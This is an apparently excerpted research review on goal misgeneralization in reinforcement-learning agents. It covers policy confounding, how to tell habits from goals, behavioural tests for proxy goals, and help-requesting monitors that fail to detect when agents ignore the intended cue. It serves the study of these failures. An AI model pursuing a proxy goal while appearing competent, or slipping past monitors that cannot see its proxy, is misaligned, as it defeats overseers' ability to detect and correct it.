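Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a sound learns little about a light that later accompanies the sound, because the food is no longer a surprise. Brown and Young took some inspiration from a classic model of conditioning that predicts blocking.

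### How well the predictions hold up

Brown and Young fitted 57 quantities (the saliency matrix, τ and a common starting value for the latent numbers) to the observed choices of all 298 agents. The fitted matrix implies a strength of 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Shapes are stronger than colors on average, but red and blue are both stronger than diamond. If the latent numbers start at zero, these strengths imply that shape accounts for about 67% of the value of a red cross but 44% of the value of a red diamond. This agrees with the choices of the two agents trained on those objects.

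The method was compared with simpler or altered versions of itself. Each was scored by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed outcomes, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
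| Adds values for pairs of features, but no effect of one feature on another | 0.1605 | 0.2009 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Ignores everything but the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

A model that fitted a separate value for every feature of every agent would score 0.1247 on the full data, which is the best that simply adding features could achieve. The method gets about 89% of the way from blind guessing to that score without looking at the individual agent's choices.

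The scores in the first two rows are nearly equal, which counts against the claim that order matters. When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, the scores were 0.1532 and 0.1554, and the difference was smaller than either score's standard error. They conclude that order has a real but small effect, and that their model may not fully capture it.

The tie is probably due partly to the choice of training histories. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 had goals with no feature in common and 8 trained on the same object twice, so order could make much difference only for the other 40. The last column of the table is more favourable to the full method. The two models are the same when there is only one stage to fit, so the gap between them on two-stage agents should come from how they treat the sequence. But the firmest result here is that the model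 that ignores everything but the last stage scores much worse, so knowing what an agent trained on earlier matters more for predicting what it will pursue than knowing exactly when it trained on it.

These results all come from one kind of maze, one learning algorithm (PPO) and one network design, with at most two stages of training. Each agent had only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for the single seeds. That argument is reasonable for the averages but weaker for the individual agents they use as illustrations, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents varied a lot with the seed alone.

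### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

The 2022 test in the yellow-line maze compared one colour with one shape, whereas Brown and Young averaged over several colours and several shapes. The two results seem opposite, but they measure different things, and Brown and Young's results include a case in which the agent pursued colour over shape.

The images were also very different. In Brown and Young's mazes every cell is 16×16 pixels, enough to tell a cross from a ring, while the gem and the line in the 2022 maze often covered only one to four pixels. Yellow appears in two colour grids, whereas red, blue and green each appear in one. The black walls made one of the three training colours nearly useless as a cue, which lowers the average for colour. The two teams also used different networks. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters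 most. However, the preference for the yellow gem in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's clearer images suggests that resolution is not the only factor.

Brown and Young attribute their result to a general tendency of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, to favour shape. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018), one of the studies they cite for this, gives it little support. It found that such networks came to classify new objects by shape only after training on categories defined by shape. Networks trained on colour categories came to favour colour, and needed less data to do so.

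Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) report similar evidence in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*. They rewarded a reinforcement learning agent in a simulated room for bumping into whichever of two objects matched a word. They also taught it a made-up word that always went with one colour and one shape, then made it choose between an object of that colour and an object of that shape. After learning eight colour words and eight shape words, the agent favoured colour. It showed a marked preference for shape only when trained on twenty shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that earlier reports of a shape preference reflect the training data more than the network design. Shape's advantage in Brown and Young's mazes is therefore probably specific to those shapes and colours.

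### Do simpler cues win?

The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* offers a more general guess, that agents tend to learn simple goals because more settings of the network's parameters produce them.

The best evidence about which cue an agent will pursue comes from image classifiers. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, 2021) trained networks on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the correct label perfectly. When they then tested the networks on pictures in which the cues disagreed, three very different network designs all relied overwhelmingly on colour, and the result held over ten random starts.

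Scimeca and colleagues also measured each cue's simplicity separately from preference, by looking for the smallest network that could learn the labels from that cue alone. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. One of the three designs relied on the other cues enough to rank them, and its order of preference matched their order of simplicity.

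They also ran an experiment similar to one the forum post later proposed. They perturbed the parameters of networks that relied on a particular cue, then retrained them on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large perturbations, while those that had relied on another cue tended to switch to colour. This supports the idea that colour solutions take up more of the space of possible networks. Robustness to perturbation didn't match simplicity perfectly, though, because shape solutions withstood larger perturbations than size solutions did.

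A comment on the forum post suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how many solutions exist. Other classifier studies fit both explanations about equally well, because simple cues are usually quick to learn. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that networks favoured a low-level pattern over symbols, which took far longer to learn. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matches how easily those features could be decoded from an untrained network.

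Brown and Young's results suggest that learning order matters. A red cross followed by a red diamond involves the same features as the reverse sequence, so simplicity alone can't explain why the resulting preferences differ. Their method also suggests how a small head start could grow into a strong preference, because once one feature accounts for most of the goal's value, the others can gain little. But the strengths in their saliency matrix come from the agents' choices, so they don't independently show that the preferred features were simpler or quicker to learn.

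An agent trained only on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, even though redness and the cross shape came with reward equally often. How often a cue comes with reward therefore cannot explain this preference, though it may matter for proxies such as keys.

Simplicity seems to predict fairly well which cue a network will rely on when one is much easier to recognize than the other, as colour was for Scimeca and colleagues' classifiers, but it doesn't help when the cues are about equally simple. The red and green grids are equally easy for a network to read, and which one an agent came to rely on depended largely on its random seed. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger also found agents' choices hard to explain in another simple environment. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often choosing one over another for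 no apparent reason. Dorn and colleagues suspect that subtle features of the environment influence the choice. If so, the same agent could pursue different goals in levels that look much alike to a person.

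## Cues that the agent's own routine makes reliable

In the corner maze, experimenters made the corner a reliable cue by putting the cheese there. An agent can also make a cue reliable through its own behaviour. *Bad Habits*, by Miguel Suau, Matthijs Spaan and Frans Oliehoek, named this *policy confounding* and gave the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. The robot always takes the corridor to the coffee machine because it is shorter than going through the printer room, so it is only ever in the printer room to make copies. If the corridor is blocked and the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee, it comes back with a copy of a paper.

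Being in the printer room is a reliable cue to make copies only because the robot never goes there for any other reason. Nobody designed the office to create this correlation.

### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau and colleagues reproduced this in a small gridworld. In the starting cell, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two exits at the far end gives a reward of 1. The other exit gives −1, and every step gives −0.1. The agent always sees its position but sees the signal only at the start. It can remember the signal because its network receives a stack of recent observations.

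A trained agent moves up at once if the signal is green and down if it is purple, then follows that path to the matching exit. After the first move, its position reveals what the signal was, so it can ignore the signal and still choose correctly every time. This works only if the two routes do not overlap, because the agent would still need the signal in any cell they shared. An agent that wandered around the maze would need to remember the signal until it reached the exits.

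In the test, a patch of ice in the middle of the maze makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. An agent that saw green and slipped down should head back up to the green exit. Suau and colleagues' PPO-trained agents could no longer choose the correct exit.

The ice only puts the agent in situations it could have reached in training, by seeing green and then walking to the lower path. Suau and colleagues therefore call this a failure of *out-of-trajectory generalization*. In the corner maze, the agent could not have learned that the cheese mattered and the corner didn't, however much it explored during training. The T-Maze's training level does contain the necessary experience, but the agent stops encountering it once it settles into a routine.

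### Enough information for one route

Suau and colleagues define a *state representation*, Φ, as a rule that keeps some of the variables the agent has observed and drops the rest. A representation is *Markov* if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and what comes next from every possible state:

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and Pr(Φ(s′) | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a).

Here, s is the full state, a the action, R the immediate reward and s′ the next state. The representation is *minimal* if dropping any further variable would make these equations fail somewhere. In the T-Maze, a minimal representation consists of the initial signal and the current position.

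A representation is *π-Markov* if the equations hold for the states that a policy π visits and the actions it takes there. For the agent with two separate routes, position alone is enough after the first move. An agent that never moved would need no variables, because its position and reward would never change.

The "do" test, from causal inference, checks whether position determines the reward. It compares observing that a variable has a value with setting it to that value. When the agent follows its usual routes, observing it at the green exit implies a reward of +1, because it goes there only after a green signal. But do(position = green exit) means placing the agent there whatever signal it received, so the reward could be +1 or −1. A representation is confounded by the policy if observing and setting give different predictions about the reward or what comes next.

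Suau and colleagues prove that seeing a variable's value and setting it to that value must sometimes give different predictions whenever an agent following a policy needs only some of the variables in a minimal representation. If the predictions were always the same, the smaller representation would work in every state. It would then be Markov, so the larger one would not be minimal.

A routine can also make an irrelevant variable useful. In another of their examples, the agent always starts in the same cell and can see a clock. If it always takes the same route, it can choose each move from the time alone. This is much like memorizing "up four, right four", and a single delay could cause the agent to make every later move in the wrong place.

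Relying on the surroundings instead of memory can be an advantage. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal in a 13×13 grid, with or without a visible path. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than an agent with 64 weights per action and no visible path. The researchers compare such a path to a folded page corner, which reliably shows where a reader stopped. The T-Maze agent's position is a less dependable record, because it reveals the signal only while the agent keeps to its routine.

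### Key2Door and Diversion

Two other grids test the same idea. In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key near one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other end. It sees only its position, so it has to remember whether it has passed the key. During training it always starts near the key, so it has the key when it approaches the door. In the test it starts in the second-to-last cell, close to the door and without the key.

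The Diversion task requires no memory. The agent sees eight yes-or-no values, seven for its column and one for its row. Its usual route stays in the top row, so it can ignore the row value. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row.

| Grid | Needed everywhere | Enough on the usual route | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | Signal and position | Position | Ice moves the agent to the other path |
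| Key2Door | Position and whether it has the key | Position | The agent starts near the door without the key |
| Diversion | Column and row | Column | A sign sends the agent into the other row |

### A skill that the agents learned and then lost

Suau and colleagues trained ten PPO agents in each grid and regularly ran them in the test version. At first, their average test score rose along with their training score. Once the agents settled on a route, the test score fell, although they still did well in training.

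To check whether the T-Maze agents were ignoring the signal, Suau and colleagues changed it from green to purple in the stack of past observations, left everything else the same, and measured how much the network's action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it changed the probabilities a great deal in the top right cell, near the exits. By 100,000 steps, it no longer had an effect there, and the agent was using the signal only at the start.

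This is strong evidence that the agents learned to use the signal near the exits and then stopped. The signal was still in the network's input, so they did not run out of memory.

Other agents used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. A DQN agent trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of past experiences that includes routes it no longer takes. When the buffer could hold 100,000 experiences, the DQN agents did well in both versions of all three grids, long after they had settled on a route. When it could hold only 10,000, their test performance declined.

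Each buffer discards its oldest experiences first, and the agents stopped making random moves after 20,000 steps. By step 30,000, the small buffer no longer contained any experiences from those first 20,000 steps, whereas the large one would keep some until step 120,000.

More random moves can also help. In the T-Maze, DQN agents with the small buffer still passed the test if they kept making random moves 10% of the time. PPO agents no longer got worse in the test when a random action replaced their chosen one 20% of the time. Random actions also helped in Diversion but weren't enough in Key2Door.

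Figures from the follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits*, suggest why. In a corridor with only two possible moves, half of all random actions are correct, so an agent that acts randomly 20% of the time still makes the right move about 90% of the time. In the follow-up's version of Key2Door, such an agent lacks the key on at most about one in a thousand of its visits to the cell before the door. Even an agent that moves entirely at random has the key on 83% of its visits to that cell. Random moves therefore give the agent very little practice at turning back for the key.

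Adding much more noise could change which route is best, and random moves may be unsafe outside a simulation. Hiding the misleading cue wouldn't work here either, because the agent needs its position to navigate.

### Why PPO was so vulnerable

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau traces much of PPO's failure to a common setting. He trained agents in the same three grids, using either advantages or *Q-values*. A Q-value is the total future reward expected after an action. The advantage is the Q-value minus the critic's prediction. If the critic's representation treats several states as the same, the advantage can be written as

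A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

P is how often this state–action pair occurs among all pairs that share its representation, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other pairs. The factor 1 − P makes an update smaller when the agent does what it usually does.

Suppose a Key2Door agent makes the right move 90% of the time, and its critic estimates value from the agent's position alone. In the cell before the door, moving towards the door with the key has a Q-value of 1 but an advantage of just 0.006. Making the same move without the key has a Q-value of 0 and an advantage of −0.994. Training on Q-values strongly reinforces the routine move at almost every visit. Training on advantages gives a single visit without the key more than 150 times as much weight as a routine one.

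PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both versions of all three grids, while those trained on Q-values did badly in the tests. A simpler learning algorithm gave similar results.

The earlier PPO agents had also used advantages, but most versions of PPO normalize them, usually by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. If nearly all the advantages in a batch are tiny, normalizing makes them large again. When Suau compared PPO with and without normalization in Key2Door, the agents with it did badly in the test, which is good evidence that normalization matters in that grid.

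How advantages help is less clear. In the T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept using many routes, while the others settled on one route for each signal. This varied experience may explain some of the improvement. Larger batches also helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the T-Maze. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, and notes that advantages do not guarantee that an agent learns to use the right information.

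### Starting away from the usual route

Another remedy is to start training episodes in places the agent would not normally reach. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cross-shaped grid where the agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has a different starting arm and background colour. On the shortest routes, the agent can choose the right direction from the colour alone. If it also visited the other arms in each level, it would see each colour paired with every direction.

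Ordinary PPO agents learned all four levels perfectly but did not generalize to a white background. The proposed method, Explore-Go, begins each episode with a random number of exploratory steps. It then treats the state the agent has reached as the starting point and trains the agent only on what follows. Agents trained this way generalized much better to the white background.

In Four Rooms, a larger gridworld, DQN agents that explored more throughout training visited more places but did worse in new levels than agents trained with Explore-Go. Weltevrede and colleagues think this is partly because an agent that keeps exploring doesn't learn how much reward it could earn by acting well from each new place. Explore-Go might also help in Key2Door, if some episodes then began near the door without the key, but they didn't test it there.

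Similar failures occur outside gridworlds. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tested trained agents by having them take control of a simulated robot partway through another agent's successful run. PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot failed from 3.9% of the states in their own runs but from 81.6% of the states in other PPO agents' runs. For soft actor-critic agents, which train on stored experience as DQN agents do, the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 38%, so a replay buffer does not always prevent the problem. Starting some training episodes from the agent's own earlier states cut the soft actor-critic agents' failures by more than a factor of three in most settings.

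These results don't show that a misleading cue caused every failure. Balancing a humanoid in an unfamiliar posture may just be hard, and a four-legged robot rarely fell in the same test. Suau and colleagues still consider the failures a simple form of policy confounding.

### Wrong goal or wrong habit?

If a T-Maze agent sees green, slips to the lower path and walks straight to the purple exit, it may be competently pursuing the wrong goal. It may instead be following a habit, such as "from the lower path, take the lower exit", or acting sensibly on a mistaken belief that the signal was purple. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this last possibility for agents in gridworlds and argues that behaviour alone cannot settle the question.

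Some cases are easier to classify. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), a racing drone trained on a single track turned right on a new one and crashed, because the first turn in training had been to the right. It would be odd to call turning right its goal rather than a habit. Diversion also looks like habit, since the agent carries on as if it were still in the top row.

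Psychologists' standard test for telling goals from habits in animals is outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it is full, and see whether it still presses the lever when no food comes. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that rats tend to stop after moderate training, which suggests they were pressing to get food, but often continue after extensive training, which suggests a habit. The T-Maze agents changed in a somewhat similar way, using the signal near the exits early in training and ignoring it later.

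In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a version of this test for AI agents. It would not work well on most of the agents discussed here, because once training stops, their networks cannot detect that a reward has become worthless. Even an agent whose goal really was the cheese would keep going to it. Schulz and Scheuber themselves argue that behaviour in such simple tasks reveals little. They would also switch off the part of the network that links the cue to the response, if they could isolate it.

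An older experiment with rats is easier to adapt. In the protocol in *Apparatus design and behavioural testing protocol*, a rat starts in the bottom arm of a cross-shaped maze and learns to find food in the right-hand arm. The experimenter then releases it from the top arm. A rat that has learned where the food is turns left to reach the same arm, while one that has learned to turn right does so again and ends up in the opposite arm. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes related experiments by the psychologist Edward Tolman, who trained rats either to go to a fixed place or to make a fixed turn.

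In the T-Maze, a researcher could block the lower path beyond the ice but leave a detour. An agent seeking the purple exit should take it, while one that had only memorized a move for each cell would probably get stuck. As a related check, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how well agents in their mazes achieved the proxy goal when it conflicted with the intended one. The agents still reached the proxy goal, which is evidence of a wrong goal rather than a general breakdown in behavior.

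Suau and colleagues report only average reward in the test, which doesn't distinguish agents that went straight to the wrong exit from agents that got stuck on the way. For now, "habit" is the safer description, because a simple rule based on position explains the results without assuming that the agent's goal is to reach the wrong exit.

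## Detecting a proxy from behaviour

An average test score doesn't show how an agent failed. To detect a proxy goal, a tester also has to record the agent's routes and compare them with those that other goals would produce.

### A test procedure

The experiments with planted cues suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. List the goals that would have earned a high score in training.
2. Build levels in which those goals call for different behaviour.
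3. Check that the agent is still competent in those levels.
4. Measure how well it achieves the intended goal and each proxy on the list.
5. Subtract the successes it would have had by accident.

A list of candidate proxies can start with whatever stayed constant in training or always accompanied the reward, such as a place, a direction, a colour or the length of the episode.

In the test levels, an agent should then lose true reward by pursuing any of the proxies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues need only possibly distinguishing levels, because they want levels that can discourage the proxy in training. In such levels, some agents that seek the corner cross the cheese on the way and lose nothing, so it is better to test with levels in which every good route to the proxy loses true reward.

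Langosco and colleagues checked competence in CoinRun by counting how often the agent died or got stuck in levels like those it had trained on. Repeating the check in the test levels is useful because the change that separates the goals might also confuse the agent. In their conference slides, they illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives. If the agent misses the coin under those conditions, the miss is not evidence about its goal.

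Accidental successes can be common. In the open 5×5 grid, a corner-seeker on average starts four steps from the corner and so passes through four of the 24 cells where the cheese could be. It therefore collects the cheese in 100 of the 600 levels, or one in six. Suppose a trained agent succeeds in half the levels. If it behaves like a cheese-seeker in a fraction q of them and like a corner-seeker in the rest, then q + (1 − q)/6 = 0.5, so q is only 0.4.

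A platform game has no such simple formula, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Agents that had trained only with the coin at the end of the level still misgeneralized less often than this baseline predicts. They may have been slightly drawn to the coin. But Langosco and colleagues counted an episode as misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end, so deaths along the way could also have lowered the rate.

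### Agents and devices

A tester who sees an agent walk to an empty corner still has to decide whether the walk was purposeful. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat this as a choice between two kinds of explanation. An "agent", in their narrower sense, acts to achieve some goal. A "device" follows a rule that maps what it observes directly to an action. If both explanations are equally likely at the outset, the probability that a trajectory τ came from an agent is

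P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the trajectory averaged over all the goals under consideration, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over all the rules.

To calculate p_agt, Orseau and colleagues assume that a goal-seeker makes one of the best moves for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. They average over every ε from 0 to 1, so the tester doesn't have to assume how competent the agent is. Their devices react only to the last move and the kind of cell directly ahead. Four moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. One of their example devices follows walls, much like the decision tree in the MiniGrid case study.

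Suppose a corner-seeker in the open 5×5 grid goes up four times and then right four times, with the cheese somewhere off its route. The tester considers each of the 25 cells as a possible goal. On each of the first four steps, up and right are equally good ways to reach the corner, so a perfect corner-seeker would take this route with probability 1/16. Averaging over ε multiplies this by 1/9, and the corner is one of 25 possible goals, so it contributes about 0.00028. The other cells bring the route's total probability to about 0.0003.

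But a device that starts facing up could make the same moves by going straight and turning right at each wall. Averaged over all the rules, including partly random ones, the trajectory has a probability of 1/2800, or about 0.00036. The test therefore gives slightly less than even odds that the walk was goal-directed. Inner walls would help tell the two explanations apart, because the shortest route to the corner would then turn left at some walls and right at others, and the device can't distinguish those walls.

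Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of scripted behaviour in a 20×20 grid. The table gives negative log-probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Scripted behaviour | Explained by a goal | Explained by a rule | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
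| Wanders after its starting cell has changed | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misgeneralizing walk in the second row is about eight million times more probable if the walker has a goal. The wanderer in the third row imitates an agent that has memorized one route. It moves at random for up to 50 steps, and if it crosses the memorized route, it follows that route to the end. A rule explains its behaviour about 14 times better than a goal does.

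The agent that always finds the goal also scores 0.9999, so the test detects goal-directedness but cannot show that the goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization therefore also requires a low test reward. The same calculation gives a probability for each possible goal, which would help to identify where the agent is heading.

These figures show that the definition separates clear cases. They are weaker evidence that the test would work on trained networks, because the researchers wrote the trajectories themselves and a shortest path is easy to tell from a random walk. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that sensible prior probabilities for the goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

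MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal explanation with random guessing instead of with devices. Their score is the average improvement in the log-probability of the agent's moves when the best-fitting goal-seeker predicts them. In their example, a mouse with cheese on its left or right scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves. A mouse that always goes away from it gets the same score, because its moves are just as predictable from the cheese's position. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a related ratio, which compares how likely a policy is to arise from optimizing a random reward with how likely it is to arise from picking a policy at random.

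All of these measures still need levels in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy require different moves. If the cheese is in the corner, the hypothesis that the agent seeks cheese and the hypothesis that it seeks the corner predict the same moves and get the same score.

### A wall the agent can run through

In CoinRun, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. It might have been trying to move right, or heading for the wall that had always stood beside the coin. To distinguish these two proxies, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and ran through it and kept going right every time, so the true rate of exceptions is probably below about 3%.

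The critic had learned a different proxy from the actor's. Langosco and colleagues showed it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. It predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the agent ran through the passable wall, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. An actor that shared the critic's proxy would have stopped there or turned back.

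The actor and the critic could differ because every successful training episode ended at the coin, beside the wall, so neither learned anything about what lay beyond the wall. The critic also influences the actor only during training. Its predictions are therefore an unreliable guide to what the actor will pursue. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true values.

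The experiment rules out the wall as the actor's goal but leaves other explanations possible. The agent always starts on the left, so "get as far from the start as possible" predicts the same 114 results as "move right". Starting the agent in the middle of a level, with open ground on both sides, would help distinguish the two. The agent could also have no goal, and run right and jump over obstacles only as a reaction to the scene.

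### Success maps and preference scores

When the candidate proxy is a place, a tester can put the rewarded object in each cell in turn and record how often the agent reaches it. A corner-seeker that starts in the bottom left of the open 5×5 grid and picks at random among the shortest routes would produce this map:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
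| Top row | 1% | 7% | 21% | 50% | 100% |
| Row 2 | 7% | 23% | 43% | 57% | 50% |
| Row 3 | 21% | 43% | 51% | 43% | 21% |
| Row 4 | 50% | 57% | 43% | 23% | 7% |
| Bottom row | start | 50% | 21% | 7% | 1% |

The map shows that the successes lie along the way to the top right. The 33% average on its own could suggest an agent that looks for cheese but isn't very good at it. A competent cheese-seeker would score 100% everywhere. An agent that goes to the corner first and looks for cheese only when it gets close would have a patch of high scores around the corner.

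Langosco and colleagues' experiment, which placed the cheese within a region around the corner during training, comes close to such a map. However, it gives only one success rate for each region size, so it doesn't show where in the maze the agent failed. With enough test runs, a statistical model can also estimate which features of a maze predict success, such as the distance between the cheese and the corner.

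For proxies such as colours and shapes, preference scores like those of Brown and Young are more useful. Counting the episodes in which the agent reaches neither object prevents a loss of competence from being mistaken for a preference.

### Letting the agent ask for help

All these tests require someone to build the right levels in advance. Another approach is to have the agent detect during a run that its situation is unfamiliar and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this in CoinRun. They trained a novice with the coin always at the right-hand end and an expert with the coin in random places. They then ran the novice in 1,000 levels with random coin positions. Whenever the novice asked for help, the expert chose the move for that step.

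The researchers tried five signals based on the novice's action probabilities. One triggers a request when even the most likely move has a low probability. They set the thresholds by measuring the same quantities in training, so a request might mean, for example, that the novice was less confident than in 80% of its training steps.

All five signals did better than no help, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the novice requested help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of the level.

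One possible reason is that moving the coin doesn't seem to have made the novice less confident overall. A threshold set so that 20% of training steps fell below it also triggered requests in about 20% of test steps. An agent that has learned to ignore coins wouldn't become less confident because a coin is in an unusual place.

Trinh and colleagues then used Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar observations into a small sphere and measures how unfamiliar a new observation is by its distance from the centre. Applied to the raw image, it did only slightly better than the action signals, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better on features from the next-to-last layer of the novice's network, but the requests it triggered still did not correlate with the coin's appearance.

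A novice that asked for help at random did significantly better than novices using any of the five action signals, and about as well as one using the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many of them come early, while the expert can still guide the novice to the coin. On this evidence, most of the benefit came from the expert making some of the moves, and very little from detecting anything unusual. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre behind the work, answers "mostly yes" to whether asking for help can mitigate the problem, which seems generous as an assessment of detection.

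The researchers trained two policies directly in the test levels to decide when to ask, to see how much better the requests could be. One received the raw image and asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the novice's internal features. It asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where the coin often lay. Both did much better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone.

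Trinh and colleagues conclude that the novice's internal state does not appear to represent the coin at all. The contrast between the two policies is good evidence that the novice's features carry little usable information about the coin, though they could still encode it weakly. If the conclusion is right, no monitor that relies only on those features could have given a warning when the coin appeared.

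### Later work on warnings

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including three from MiniGrid and 11 from Procgen. The novice can hand control to an expert and later take it back, and each request carries a penalty. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. The researchers also trained policies in the test environments themselves to decide when to ask. In 15 of the 19, policies that saw the raw observation did better than those that saw only the novice's internal features or action probabilities.

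These results support the doubts about internal signals, but they provide little evidence about proxy goals. In the CoinRun environment, for example, the test levels are harder than the training levels, but the coin is not moved. A novice may well become uncertain on a difficult level, but it may stay confident when it is pursuing a proxy.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, 2025) proves that, in general, an agent must keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in a standard sense, however, both the rate of asking and the regret can fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for environments where some mistakes are permanent.

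Both results assume that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. This assumption is weak when the agent has a proxy goal. If the agent's measure of similarity ignores coins, it will treat a level with the coin in the middle as familiar and apply what it learned in the wrong place.

Much more capable systems also struggle to know when to ask. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that leading coding agents scored 75–89% when they had all the information they needed, but 4–24% when they had to notice that something was missing or ambiguous. The researchers report that reinforcement learning can close this gap.

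Recent work on robots places more emphasis on when a warning comes. *ReAP* (2026) scores monitors partly on how early in a failed run they raise the first alarm, and *Progress Probes P²* (2026) looks for early signs of failure in the activations of the network that controls the robot. *RESCUE* (2026) introduces a test of whether an alarm is still useful. It restores the state saved when the alarm went off, tries the available interventions from there, and measures how often the task can still succeed.

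The same check would be easy in a gridworld. A researcher could save the state whenever the agent asks for help, let an expert take over, and measure how much of the reward the expert can still get. A request at the end wall would probably score badly if the level makes it hard to go back for the coin.

### Proxies nobody thought of

The most serious objection to behavioural tests is that many goals fit the same behaviour, and testers find only the proxies they think of. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might explain what their agents did, but say that for their purposes it was enough to show that one plausible proxy exists.

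Detecting a proxy goal from behaviour resembles inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers infer a reward function from behaviour. In both cases, more than one goal can explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every level, so no experiment could detect the difference. The ambiguity is a problem when the goals would lead to different behaviour in a level that nobody has tried. Testing more levels can reduce it, but only if they vary the features that would make the agent's behaviour depend on which goal it has.

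A measure of goal-directedness can give the wrong goal a higher score than the true one. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policies for a 4×10 gridworld with a cliff, in which the rewarded region covered between one and four cells. As the region grew, the true reward explained the behaviour less well, because more policies would have done well on it. A narrower goal that included only the nearest rewarded cells still explained the behaviour well. An agent whose goal is to reach any of several cells can therefore look like one whose goal is a particular cell, until a test blocks the way to that cell. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that their score can be misleadingly low if the agent pursues something the tester didn't measure.

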